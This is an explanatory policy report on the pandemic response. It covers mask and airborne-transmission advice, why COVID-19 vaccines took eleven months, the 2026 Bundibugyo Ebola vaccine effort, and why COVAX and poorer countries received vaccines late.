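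Soares-Weiser's reading is better because the interval includes a 16% reduction, which is larger than the one in Bangladesh. Many of the trials also tested advice to wear a mask, which has little effect if few people follow it. In *A conversation with Jason Abaluck, Professor, Economics, Yale University School of Management*, Abaluck says earlier studies probably failed to increase mask wearing. His own trial raised it by about 30 percentage points, so he thinks a larger increase might reduce infections further. But a government needs to know what its advice will achieve when people often ignore it, and the trials suggest that such advice has a modest benefit at best.

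### Droplets and aerosols

People exhale wet particles of many sizes. In the traditional account of how colds and influenza spread, large droplets travel a short distance and land on someone's eyes, nose or mouth, or on a surface that someone then touches. Aerosols are particles small enough to float and be inhaled. A droplet 100 microns (a tenth of a millimetre) across falls from mouth height to the ground in about five seconds. Falling speed in still air rises roughly with the square of the diameter, so a 5-micron particle takes about 400 times as long, or over half an hour. Air currents can keep it up longer.

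Medical guidance traditionally put the boundary between droplets and aerosols at 5 microns. Physicists who study aerosols put it closer to 100 microns, which means many particles that doctors expected to fall quickly can float across a room.

If the virus spreads mainly by large droplets, people should keep a metre or two apart, wash their hands and clean surfaces. If it spreads by aerosols, they should also open windows, filter the air, meet outdoors and wear masks indoors even when they sit far apart. In a simple model of a room with well-mixed air, the chance of infection is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the average number of infectious doses a person inhales. If n is 0.5, doubling the supply of fresh air halves n and cuts the chance of infection from 39% to 22%, but it would do almost nothing against large droplets.

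Ventilation helps less at close range, where aerosols reach people before dispersing. According to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the risk from aerosols is highest near an infected person but extends beyond two metres. This made aerosol spread easy to confuse with spread by larger droplets, because both would cause the most infections among people standing close together.

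*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the resistance to 1910, when Charles Chapin, an influential American health official, argued that infection through the air was very unlikely. He was trying to overcome the old belief that foul air caused disease. His view became the accepted one. Scientists demonstrated in 1962 that tuberculosis was airborne, but doctors continued to accept airborne transmission mainly for diseases that clearly infected people in other rooms.

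### From denial to new terminology

CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that on 7 February 2020 Junji Cao, an aerosol scientist in China, told his colleague Lidia Morawska in Australia that authorities might overlook airborne spread. On 28 March WHO stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne and called contrary claims misinformation. Morawska and other scientists emailed WHO's emergency leaders on 1 April, Medical Brief reports, and two days later she presented their evidence by video to a meeting that included WHO's infection-control advisers. On 6 July she and Donald Milton, an American expert on airborne infection, published an open letter supported by 239 scientists, which asked health bodies to recommend better ventilation and less crowding indoors.

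The changes in WHO's wording up to 2021 come from the timeline in *Changing views of how COVID spreads*.

| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" |
| 9 July 2020 | Short-range aerosol spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out" |
| 20 October 2020 | Aerosol spread "can occur in specific settings", such as restaurants and choir practices |
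| 30 April 2021 | Aerosols can remain suspended or travel more than a metre |
| 23 December 2021 | First use of "airborne" to describe how the virus spreads |
| 18 April 2024 | New terminology for all diseases that spread through the air |

The CDC was also slow. Jimenez and colleagues recount that it acknowledged airborne spread on its website in September 2020, removed the text three days later and accepted the importance of inhaled aerosols only in May 2021. Neither agency ran a major campaign to publicise its change of position. Nogrady (2024) reports that WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, said in November 2022 that WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier.

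The 2024 terminology, which WHO agreed with the CDC and three other public health agencies, drops the 5-micron boundary. Particles of any size are now "infectious respiratory particles", and transmission "through the air" includes both inhaling them and having them land on the eyes, nose or mouth. The new terms removed much of the confusion but did not settle which precautions hospitals should take.

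### How much proof the agencies demanded

WHO had reasons to be cautious about calling the virus airborne. In June 2020 it reasonably objected that laboratory experiments had used powerful nebulisers, which spray the virus differently from a human cough, and that genetic material found in hospital air might not have come from infectious virus. Calling the virus airborne would also have increased demand for respirators, tight-fitting masks that filter fine particles. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) confirms that supplies of protective equipment were particularly constrained at the start of the pandemic.

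The advantage of respirators over surgical masks was uncertain. For most of the pandemic, British health workers wore surgical masks outside intensive care, a policy the doctors' union called a "matter of life and death", according to the BBC's *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told*. Trials that WHO reviewed in 2020 had found no clear difference between respirators and surgical masks. A British government group, the Respiratory Evidence Panel, later judged that respirators were probably the most effective, followed by surgical masks and then cloth ones.

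But thin evidence was a reason for saying that nobody yet knew how much the virus spread through the air, not for denying that it did. WHO called for high-quality research, including randomised trials, to resolve the question of airborne spread. It did not require such trials for the older view that droplets or surfaces were the main route, which it presented as established although no trial had shown this for the new virus. The same document also advised health workers in affected areas to wear masks throughout their shifts, although no study had tested this.

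Japan's advice covered aerosols and was still simple, as the agencies' defenders also say advice has to be. In March 2020 its experts began warning people to avoid closed spaces, crowded places and close contact, which people could do without knowing which particles mattered. Opening windows also didn't reduce the supply of respirators. By the standard this report applies to delays, other governments could therefore have given better advice that spring.

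Some official advisers outside WHO reached similar conclusions. Barry Jones, a campaigner for better protection of health workers, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a modelling group had advised the British government's scientific committee on 14 April 2020 that aerosol spread was likely, and that those who wrote hospital guidance ignored this advice. The Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the initial hospital guidance "flawed" because it assumed spread by contact. Hallett, the Inquiry's chair, recommends that future guidance allow for every plausible route of transmission until evidence rules it out, explain its reasoning, and come from a body that includes experts on how viruses spread.

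Officials following her rule would have given advice on ventilation earlier, but people would still have spent months disinfecting surfaces, which were also a plausible route of transmission in early 2020. The rule also doesn't settle who should get respirators when a hospital has too few. For that, officials have to admit that supply is influencing their advice, which they were reluctant to do in 2020.

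### Trust after a reversal

Trust was associated with lower infection rates across countries, so advice that damages trust could lead to more deaths later. Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, argues that officials who sound overconfident make some people suspicious immediately and leave others feeling betrayed when the advice changes. Sandman (2022) adds that such officials convince themselves they are right and then resist contrary evidence. That last claim fits WHO's behaviour after March 2020, but it is expert opinion, not a measurement.

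Experiments partly support this. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested messages about COVID-19 science on more than 6,000 Americans in 2020. Playing down uncertainty could raise support in the short term, but later reversals could weaken that gain or reduce trust in science. Emphasising uncertainty also lowered trust in some contexts. In experiments published that year, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a range around a number reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings reduced it more. These studies measured reactions to short texts, and people living through a pandemic may react differently.

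Evidence on the mask reversal is weaker. In polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information fell from 83% in April 2020 to 67% in September. But the testing failures and political attacks on the agency came in the same year, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the reversal. The reversal also did not stop most Americans from accepting masks. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said they usually wore one in shops rose from 65% in June to 85% in August, as more states made them compulsory.

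Survey answers overstate how many people wear masks. Abaluck and colleagues report that more than 80% of Bangladeshis in a telephone survey in April 2020 said they wore a mask, but observers found 51% wearing one in May and 26% in June. In rural Kenya, 88% said they wore one in public, but only about 10% did. Polls cannot show whether a reversal in public advice reduced compliance without observations of the same people before and after it.

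### How much of the delay was avoidable

The early mask advice was partly a knowledge problem, because in February 2020 nobody had good evidence on whether masking healthy people would slow this virus. The best later trial has not settled the size of the effect. Hospitals also needed the available masks. But officials failed when they told people that masks did not work, and then delayed recommending homemade ones after studies had found that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The CDC changed its advice 70 days after Hong Kong's, and WHO took another 63 days. WHO could have avoided most of that further delay, because when it changed its advice it still didn't have the direct evidence it had lacked in April.

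Even a small benefit could have mattered during that time. If masks cut the number of people each case infects by 5%, new infections would be about 40% lower after ten rounds of transmission, or roughly 50 days (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

The slow acceptance of airborne spread was mostly an institutional failure. The evidence was incomplete in March 2020, but WHO denied airborne spread more firmly than that evidence justified, and it took 13 months to state plainly that aerosols could linger in a room. Some researchers told Nogrady that earlier recognition could have saved lives. That is likely, but nobody has reliably estimated how many, partly because better advice would have helped only where people could open windows, meet outdoors or pay for improved ventilation.

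## Why the vaccines took eleven months

Scientists designed the first vaccine within three days of seeing the virus's genome, but making and testing it took almost all of the next eleven months. No official could skip that work, whereas better advice on masks or ventilation needed only a decision.

The table covers Moderna's vaccine up to the start of its large trial and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine after that. Both large trials began on the same day.

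| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | What mainly set the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 10 to 13 January | 3 | Very little, because of earlier research |
| Making and checking the first trial doses | 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Production and quality tests |
| Small trials and preparing the large ones | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Biology at first, then money and planning |
| Large trials, up to the first result | 27 July to 9 November | 105 | Recruitment and the number of infections |
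| Review, up to British authorisation | 9 November to 2 December | 23 | Rules on safety data |
| Delivery of the first doses | 2 to 8 December | 6 | Logistics |

The first authorisation of a vaccine that had passed a large trial came 327 days after the virus's genome was published, one day more than CEPI's count.

### The research behind a three-day design

An mRNA vaccine contains messenger RNA, which cells use as instructions for building proteins. The mRNA in the COVID-19 vaccines encodes the spike protein, which the virus uses to attach to human cells. The body's cells make the spike for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognise it. To target a new virus, a manufacturer changes the mRNA sequence and keeps most of the production process the same.

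Early attempts at mRNA vaccines worked badly because cells treat foreign RNA as a sign of infection, so they trigger inflammation and make less protein, including the protein the vaccine encodes. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania showed that replacing uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks, with a slightly different molecule avoided most of this reaction.

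Unprotected RNA also breaks down quickly in the body, so manufacturers wrap it in lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fat. The key ingredient is a fat that has a positive charge in acid but almost none in blood. Manufacturers mix the ingredients in acid, where the fat sticks to the negatively charged RNA. After injection, a cell takes the particle into a small compartment that turns acidic. The fat regains its charge and helps break the compartment open, which releases the RNA. Regulators approved the first drug to use this method in 2018.

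The spike caused a different problem, because it changes shape when the virus enters a cell and can do so prematurely in a vaccine. Many antibodies against the new shape do not block the virus. In 2017 researchers including Barney Graham at the US National Institutes of Health and Jason McLellan, then at Dartmouth, reported that they could hold the MERS virus's spike in its original shape by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, a stiffer one. The new coronavirus was similar enough for scientists to find the matching positions from its genome. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech both used this change in their vaccines.

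Oxford University's vaccine also drew on work against MERS. It delivers the spike gene in ChAdOx1, a harmless chimpanzee virus that Oxford had already tested in people in a MERS vaccine.

According to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, a new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve, but decades of earlier research, including mRNA work aimed at cancer, made the COVID-19 vaccines faster. Some of that speed was luck, because a vaccine against a virus from a less studied family would have taken longer to design. Preparation could also have gone further. A team in Texas had manufactured a vaccine against the original SARS virus by 2016 but could not find money to test it in people.

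### Waiting for immunity and for infections

Funding did not delay the first trial. Stéphane Bancel, Moderna's chief executive, emailed CEPI on 20 January to ask for about a million dollars. CEPI's *Pandemic speed* (2025) reports that Richard Hatchett, CEPI's head, agreed seven minutes later. Moderna finished its first batch on 7 February. It then had to show that the doses were pure and sterile, which takes weeks because laboratories must wait to see whether any microbes grow.

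Moderna's first volunteer received a dose in Seattle on 16 March. Volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart, and researchers measured the full response about two weeks after the second, so the minimum was about six weeks. Comparing several dose sizes safely took longer. Moderna took 133 days to get from its first human dose to its large trial. BioNTech, which gave its first dose on 23 April, took 95 days even though it was choosing between several candidates. Some of Moderna's extra 38 days probably went on planning and contracts, which a government could have started earlier.

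The large trials had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. Pfizer's final analysis included 170 cases among roughly 43,000 people, with 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. Because the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. The trial counted only cases that began at least a week after the second dose, which excluded any case in a volunteer's first four weeks.

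After that, the wait depended on how fast the virus was spreading. If 15,000 people receive a placebo and 0.5% of them fall ill each month, the trial gains 75 cases monthly. Halving the infection rate doubles the wait, so successful lockdowns slowed vaccine research. As infections fell in Britain during the summer, the Oxford team relied increasingly on volunteers in Brazil and South Africa.

Rules also delayed the vaccines. Pfizer had planned its first analysis after 32 cases, and could have declared success if no more than 6 of them were in the vaccine group. After discussions with the FDA, the company dropped this analysis and stopped testing samples for several days. By the time it analyzed the data, it had 94 cases. The result could probably have come in October.

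But an October result might not have brought an earlier American authorisation. The FDA also required two months of follow-up after the last dose for at least half the participants, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Pfizer reached that point in the third week of November and applied on the 20th, so the wait for safety data set the American timetable in the last few weeks.

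Regulators could reach different decisions on the same evidence. On 6 September AstraZeneca, Oxford's commercial partner, paused its trials worldwide after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. Britain let its trial resume after six days, while the FDA took nearly seven weeks. Britain also authorised the Pfizer vaccine nine days before the United States. The British regulator had reviewed data as they arrived, whereas the FDA reanalysed the trial's raw data and held a public meeting of outside advisers. Hallett finds that the vaccines went through rigorous trials, so Britain's faster review doesn't appear to have sacrificed safety.

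### What governments bought

Vaccine companies normally wait for one stage of development to succeed before they pay for the next, since most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme launched in May 2020, paid companies to do the stages at the same time. They skipped no tests but built production lines while trials were still running, and the government accepted the financial risk of having to throw the doses away.

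Warp Speed backed six main candidates, two for each of three technologies. It gave Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and ordered $1.5 billion worth of doses. Pfizer took no American development money, but it received a $1.95 billion order, payable only if the vaccine won authorisation. Germany supported its partner, BioNTech, with up to €375 million. Warp Speed therefore did less to speed up Pfizer's vaccine, which finished first, than Moderna's, though the order reduced Pfizer's risk.

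Buying several vaccine candidates insures against some of them failing. CEPI backed 14 COVID-19 vaccines, and seven won approval. If each candidate has an independent 50% chance of success, a buyer with six has a 98% chance of getting at least one vaccine (1 − 0.5⁶). CEPI's first three grants, all agreed by 23 January, went to Moderna, the American company Inovio and the University of Queensland. Only Moderna's vaccine reached the market. Queensland abandoned its candidate because it made recipients falsely test positive for HIV.

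The odds are worse if the candidates can all fail for the same reason. Clive Dix, who later chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his team chose different types of vaccine from about 200 candidates to avoid this. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, set up the Taskforce in April 2020, according to the UK government's *UK Vaccine Taskforce 2020* (2020). Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, became its chair in May. She told the Inquiry that Britain needed people with industry experience inside government to coordinate the work from discovery to distribution. By the end of the year the Taskforce had secured access to seven vaccines.

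Hallett's *Module 4 Report* (2026) is far more favourable than her reports on lockdowns and testing. She credits the Taskforce, the regulator and the government's willingness to fund candidates that might fail, but she identifies a weakness in manufacturing. The Independent's *Covid inquiry* (2026) reports that the government had awarded £65 million in 2018 for a national vaccine manufacturing centre, which was not operating when the pandemic arrived. A witness blamed "a very considerable amount of dithering". Alexandra Jones, a senior civil servant, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that Britain also had little capacity for putting finished vaccine into vials. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) adds that an attempt to get the drug company GSK to make COVID-19 vaccines in Britain failed.

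These failures didn't delay the first authorisation, since Pfizer made its early British doses in Belgium. They mattered more during the rollout. In May 2020 ministers hoped to have 30 million Oxford doses by September, but they had only 530,000 ready when that vaccine's rollout began on 4 January 2021. Warp Speed aimed to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of 2020 but reached about 3 million. Earlier approval would have helped few people unless governments had also expanded production sooner.

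### Whether they could have come sooner

In March 2020 the bioethicist Nir Eyal, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the vaccine researcher Peter Smith proposed human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then infect them on purpose. Thousands of people soon offered to take part through the campaign group 1Day Sooner, and 35 members of the US Congress urged regulators to consider such trials.

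Such trials need far fewer people. Suppose 50 volunteers receive a vaccine, 50 receive a placebo, and exposure infects half of those without protection. About 25 people in the placebo group would catch the virus, compared with one or two in the vaccine group if the vaccine is 95% effective. Researchers would know whether the vaccine worked within weeks of exposure, even if the virus was barely spreading outside the trial.

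Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable cure for a volunteer who became seriously ill. To keep the danger low, researchers would have to choose healthy young adults, whose results might not apply to people over 80. A hundred volunteers are also too few to reveal much about side effects. If none of *n* vaccinated people suffers a particular reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 50 people that is 6%, and for 20,000 it is about one in 6,700. Even the large trials were too small to detect the blood clots that the AstraZeneca vaccine caused in roughly one recipient in 50,000 to 100,000.

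Researchers could have reduced this problem by running a large safety trial alongside the challenge trial. The time needed to prepare a challenge trial is a stronger objection. Britain announced a challenge study in October 2020 and infected its first volunteer in March 2021, and that study tested only how much virus to use. At the same pace, a decision in April 2020 would have led to the first infections in September, with vaccine results in October at the earliest. A government that treated the work as an emergency could have moved faster, but the likely gain was weeks. Challenge trials would have been more valuable as a backup in case the epidemic faded and left the ordinary trials without enough infections.

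Governments could instead have offered unproven vaccines to those most likely to die. China began vaccinating selected workers in July 2020, and Russia approved Sputnik V in August after testing it on 76 people. The argument for early use depends on who receives the doses. Suppose a vaccine has a 50% chance of working and, if it works, prevents 80% of deaths. Among 100,000 care-home residents, 1% of whom would otherwise die that winter, early vaccination would prevent an expected 400 deaths. Side effects would have to kill one recipient in 250 to cancel that benefit. For young adults with a one-in-100,000 risk of death, one fatal reaction per 250,000 recipients would cancel the benefit.

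A vaccine released early could have made the disease worse. In the 1960s, an experimental vaccine against RSV, another respiratory virus, did so in infants, and two died. Early access would also have tempted people to leave the trials, though a government could have allocated the few available doses by lottery and compared winners with losers.

Early release might also have reduced public trust. President Trump had suggested that a vaccine might arrive before the November election. In Pew surveys, the share of Americans who would definitely or probably take one fell from 72% in May to 51% in September, and in a KFF poll that month most people worried that political pressure would lead the FDA to rush approval. The polls suggest that early release would have lowered uptake further, especially while the president was publicly pressing for speed, though nobody can say by how much.

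Spending more in advance had fewer drawbacks. In spring 2020 economists including the Nobel laureate Michael Kremer urged governments to pay for much more factory capacity before any results came in. The following year Kremer and colleagues estimated that the installed capacity to make one course of vaccine a year was worth more than $5,800 to the world, while buyers were paying $6 to $40 per course. Most of that benefit came from having more doses after authorisation. Paying in advance for trial sites, staff and doses could also have brought the large trials forward.

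If Moderna had moved from its first human dose to its large trial in 95 days, as BioNTech did, that trial would have begun on 19 June. If the later stages had then taken as long as they actually did, authorisation would have come in late October. Earlier analysis and quicker review might have saved another week or two. By this rough estimate, about six to eight weeks of the delay were due to governance and more than nine months were due to technical limits. On 19 April, the hundredth day after the genome's publication, Moderna's first volunteers had just received their second doses, so no government could have had a tested vaccine by then.

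### The 100 Days Mission and the Ebola epidemic of 2026

The 100 Days Mission tries to do more of the work before an outbreak. *100-Day Mission for Future Pandemic Vaccines* (Hernandez-Ruiz, Lopatynsky-Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes the mission's main elements, which include prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses, tested in small trials in advance. Hospital networks with pre-approved trial plans would shorten recruitment, and standby factories would speed up production. Researchers also want an early marker in the blood that reliably predicts protection. Regulators might then not have to wait for hundreds of infections in a trial, but proving that a marker works usually requires at least one trial that continues until those infections occur.

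Progress is uneven. Hernandez-Ruiz and colleagues find that low- and middle-income countries still largely lack prototype libraries and that work on early markers there is inconsistent. The United States has cut its funding for mRNA vaccine research.

An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, declared on 15 May 2026, has tested these preparations. It is caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which no vaccine existed. The licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, targets the related Zaire virus. Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial* (2026) reports that Oxford took a new ChAdOx1 vaccine from concept to clinical testing in eight weeks. Oxford announced its first human dose on 24 July, 70 days after the declaration. Swissinfo's *Ebola vaccine* calls the development significantly faster than was possible during COVID-19. It was faster than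 for Oxford's own COVID-19 vaccine, which took 104 days from the genome to the first volunteer, but Moderna's took 66.

Manufacturing was much faster. The Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, and The Straits Times' *Oxford begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* reported on 13 July that the doses were already in storage. CEPI had paid for them in advance. It also funded an mRNA vaccine from Moderna, which entered human trials on 4 August, and a third candidate based on Ervebo's technology, according to Nairametrics' *Ebola vaccine production gets $8.5 million boost as outbreak turns second-deadliest ever* (2026).

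But the trial of whether Oxford's vaccine prevents disease began only on 30 November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That was 199 days after the outbreak was declared, the same time it took to get from the coronavirus genome to the large trials of July 2020. Congo had reported 2,061 deaths by 12 August and nearly 6,000 by the end of November. Oxford took 129 days to go from its first volunteer to a larger trial, compared with 35 days for its COVID-19 vaccine in Britain.

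Some of the difference was unavoidable. The new trial vaccinates the contacts of infected people in a remote region where armed groups have attacked health workers, and Congo's regulator had to approve each vaccine. But small safety trials in healthy adults don't need an outbreak. Scientists had known of the Bundibugyo virus since 2007, and its family was among those the prototype libraries were meant to cover. In 2025, Uganda began a vaccine trial four days after declaring an outbreak of another Ebola species, because researchers had already tested a candidate for safety and stored doses in the country. The Bundibugyo safety trial was missing mainly for lack of funding. Rachael Bonawitz of CEPI told Swissinfo that companies have little reason to develop such vaccines because they cannot count on buyers.

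Congo has also tried a version of early use. In August the managers of the global Ebola vaccine stockpile released 70,000 doses of Ervebo, although nobody knew whether it protected people against Bundibugyo. allAfrica's *WHO and Africa CDC Welcome the Allocation of Ebola Vaccines* reports that 20,000 were for a trial and 50,000 for health and other frontline workers. This gives people at high risk some protection if the vaccine works, while still letting researchers test whether it does.

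Results from the vaccine trial are due in early 2027, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, has agreed to buy up to 1.5 million Oxford doses if the vaccine proves safe and effective. Its chief executive, Sania Nishtar, says in *Global vaccine group aims to buy 1.5mn doses* (2026) that WHO still has to settle the rules for using an unlicensed vaccine. Delivering Ervebo under similar rules cost about $120 a dose. At that price, delivering 1.5 million doses would cost $180 million, more than four times what Gavi had contributed to speed up their development.

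## Why poorer countries were vaccinated late

A year after Britain gave the first dose, 68.8% of people in high-income countries had completed a course of COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 3.6% in low-income countries. Watson and colleagues give 50.1% for upper-middle-income countries, excluding China, and 29.8% for lower-middle-income ones. Several vaccines had passed their trials by then, so the poorest countries were waiting for doses, for the staff and money to deliver them, or for both.

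### How COVAX was meant to work

During the 2009 influenza pandemic, rich countries bought nearly all the vaccine. CEPI, WHO and Gavi launched COVAX in April 2020 to prevent a repeat. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, coordinated much of the purchasing and distribution.

COVAX's founders intended it to work partly as insurance. By ordering together from a dozen companies, members would each get a share of whatever succeeded. Richer members paid for their own doses. Donors paid for those of 92 lower-income countries and gave more than $12 billion, according to Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?*

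COVAX initially aimed to secure enough vaccine for 20% of people in those 92 lower-income countries by the end of 2021, or about 950 million doses. This would cover health workers, old people and others at high risk in most countries (Gavi, 2023). COVAX planned up to 950 million more doses for members who paid for their own, and 100 million for stateless people and those in humanitarian crises.

But COVAX members could also buy directly from companies, and rich countries did so on a large scale. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ* that by mid-November 2020, high-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved just over half of the doses in known deals. Canada had ordered several doses for each resident and still claimed an allocation from COVAX in early 2021.

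COVAX also lacked money when it most needed it. It had budgeted $7 billion for manufacturing and preparing the market. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* (Eccleston-Turner and Upton, 2021) reports that COVAX needed $6.4 billion of this before the end of 2020 and missed that target. COVAX also had no right to a share of any manufacturer's production. Poorer countries have since sought such a right in talks on benefit-sharing.

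### Export bans and late deliveries

COVAX depended heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence. The first COVAX doses reached a lower-income country in January 2021, only 39 days after rich countries began vaccinating. In April, as Delta spread through India, the Indian government in effect banned vaccine exports. Shipments to COVAX did not resume until November.

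In June 2021 COVAX expected about 1.9 billion doses by the end of the year. By September it expected 1.4 billion (Paton, 2021, *Global COVID vaccine program Covax falls short of its distribution target*). UNICEF's *Joint COVAX statement on supply forecast for 2021 and early 2022* attributes the shortfall to export bans, direct deals between companies and governments, production problems and late applications for regulatory approval.

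According to The Conversation, COVAX had distributed 280.5 million doses by 15 September. By the end of the year it had delivered 830 million to lower-income countries, at least 550 million of them (about two-thirds) in the last three and a half months.

India's export ban badly damaged COVAX, but India was one of the 92 countries and was suffering one of the worst waves of the pandemic. Gavi cites an estimate that vaccination prevented 3.6 million deaths there in 2021, and more than 80% of the doses came from the Serum Institute. The ban therefore mostly moved doses from other poor countries to India.

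Rich countries restricted exports too. The United States gave its own orders priority, and in April the head of the Serum Institute publicly asked President Biden to release American raw materials. The European Union required export permits, and in March Italy used that rule to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia.

### Whether factories could have made more

In early 2021 there were too few doses for everyone at high risk, no matter how governments divided them. The shortage was partly technical, because vaccines are difficult to make. In March, a factory in Baltimore had to discard up to 15 million doses' worth of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after contaminating it with material from AstraZeneca's.

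The number of factories depended on money. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) point out that if companies wait for trial results before building large-scale capacity, mass vaccination begins at least six months after approval. They estimated that building more capacity was still worthwhile in 2021. Capacity for another billion courses a year would bring benefits of $989 per course if it was ready by April, or $576 if ready by July. Buyers were paying $6 to $40 per course.

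These estimates assume that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month in lost output, health and education, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate for lost output alone. Even if the true cost were a quarter of the assumed figure, the benefit would still be several times the price.

How governments wrote their contracts also mattered. Suppose a factory makes 100 million courses a year, and a rich country and a poor one each need 100 million. If the rich country orders first, it waits a year and the poor country waits two. If it pays to double the factory's capacity instead, it waits six months and the poor country waits a year. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommend paying for capacity. A company paid a fixed price for a fixed number of doses has little reason to hurry, since a smaller factory running longer earns the same revenue.

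The economists expected extra capacity to help the rest of the world most, because rich countries were ahead in the queue. In their model, raising capacity from 3 to 5 billion courses a year cuts the time to vaccinate 70% of people from 11.5 to 7.5 months in rich countries, and from 23 to 14.4 months worldwide.

Nobody knows how much faster manufacturers could have expanded. Glass vials, lipids and bioreactors were also scarce, so some of the extra money for vaccine factories might only have raised the price of these inputs. Castillo and colleagues wanted governments to pay to expand the supply of inputs too, and to invite bids from companies to find out how much expansion was possible. Economists had urged governments in spring 2020 to build more factories, so most of the shortage after the first few months of 2021 was a governance failure.

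Vaccine output rose quickly, and by October 2022 something other than factory capacity was holding vaccination back. Judging by Watson and colleagues' coverage figures, people had received about 8.3 billion doses by 8 December 2021. That is close to what 5 billion courses of annual capacity would have produced under the model's assumptions, so 70% of the world should have been vaccinated by about March 2022. In October 2022 the actual share was only about 64%. Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities*, put it at 77% in high- and upper-middle-income countries and 50% in poorer ones.

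### The patent waiver

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed increasing production by letting World Trade Organization (WTO) members suspend protection of patents, trade secrets, copyright and industrial designs for COVID-19 products until most of the world was immune. WTO rules normally oblige members to protect this intellectual property. More than 100 countries came to support the proposal. The Biden administration backed a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, but the European Union, Britain and Switzerland resisted.

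In June 2022, WTO members agreed to a much narrower measure that allowed developing countries, for five years, to let manufacturers use COVID-19 vaccine patents without the owners' consent. Governments could already do this, but mainly to supply their own populations, so the main change was that they could now export the doses freely. The decision did not suspend protection for trade secrets. Members postponed a decision on tests and treatments, and in early 2024 they gave up without agreement. By then no country had announced that it was using the vaccine decision.

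That doesn't prove an early waiver would have been useless, because by mid-2022 the world had plenty of doses. The South African company Aspen had a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in Africa under its own brand, but it had no orders that spring.

Cases where patents were not an obstacle provide better evidence. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, yet no other company brought a copy of its vaccine to market in 2021. Afrigen, a company in Cape Town working with WHO, made a version from public information without Moderna's help. By February 2022 it had produced only laboratory batches and still needed to scale up production and run trials. The Serum Institute, by contrast, had AstraZeneca's help as well as its permission, and was making vaccine on a large scale before the first authorisation. A patent describes an invention but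 leaves out much of what staff need to know to make consistent batches.

Patents did block some attempts to make vaccines. The Canadian company Biolyse wanted to make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for Bolivia, but it could not get a licence from Johnson & Johnson or permission from the Canadian government to proceed without one. Supporters of the waiver also argued that the threat of losing their patents would push companies to share their methods. That is plausible, though a waiver could not have forced a company to train its competitors.

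Shortages of know-how and inputs probably limited vaccine production more than patents did in 2021, so a patent waiver alone would have added few doses that year. Governments had more leverage in 2020, when they were paying companies to develop vaccines and could have required them to train other manufacturers in return.

### Who received the doses

Higher production would have shortened the wait, but governments also chose how to divide the available doses. In the first seven months, more than 80% went to high- and upper-middle-income countries, which have about half the world's people. By October 2021, low-income countries, with 8% of the world's people, had administered less than 1% of all doses.

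A worldwide shortage of doses can't explain why coverage in low-income countries was still so low at the end of the year. These countries have about 665 million people, so raising full vaccination from 3.6% to 20% would have taken about 220 million doses. Other countries had already given about 340 million boosters by 8 December. Reaching 40% coverage would have taken only about 6% of the doses already given worldwide.

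Rich countries' advance orders helped pay for the factories, so they were not simply hoarding. Any government that exported doses before protecting its own old people would also have faced angry voters. But that argument is much weaker for boosters and stockpiles than for first doses.

### Whether health services could have used more

Some countries could not use even the few doses they had. The Democratic Republic of the Congo received 1.7 million in March 2021 and gave back 1.3 million because it could not use them before they expired. Nigeria destroyed more than a million expired doses that December.

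Supply was the constraint in at least some other countries. In June 2021, WHO's Africa office reported that 18 African countries had used more than 80% of their COVAX doses and that eight had none left.

Rich countries donated vaccine in ways that made it harder to deliver. A health ministry cannot sensibly hire vaccinators or plan clinics for doses that may arrive next week or in three months. Many donated doses were also close to their expiry date, which was the main reason poor countries refused more than 100 million doses in December 2021 alone, according to UNICEF. Erratic supply therefore caused some of what looked like weak administration.

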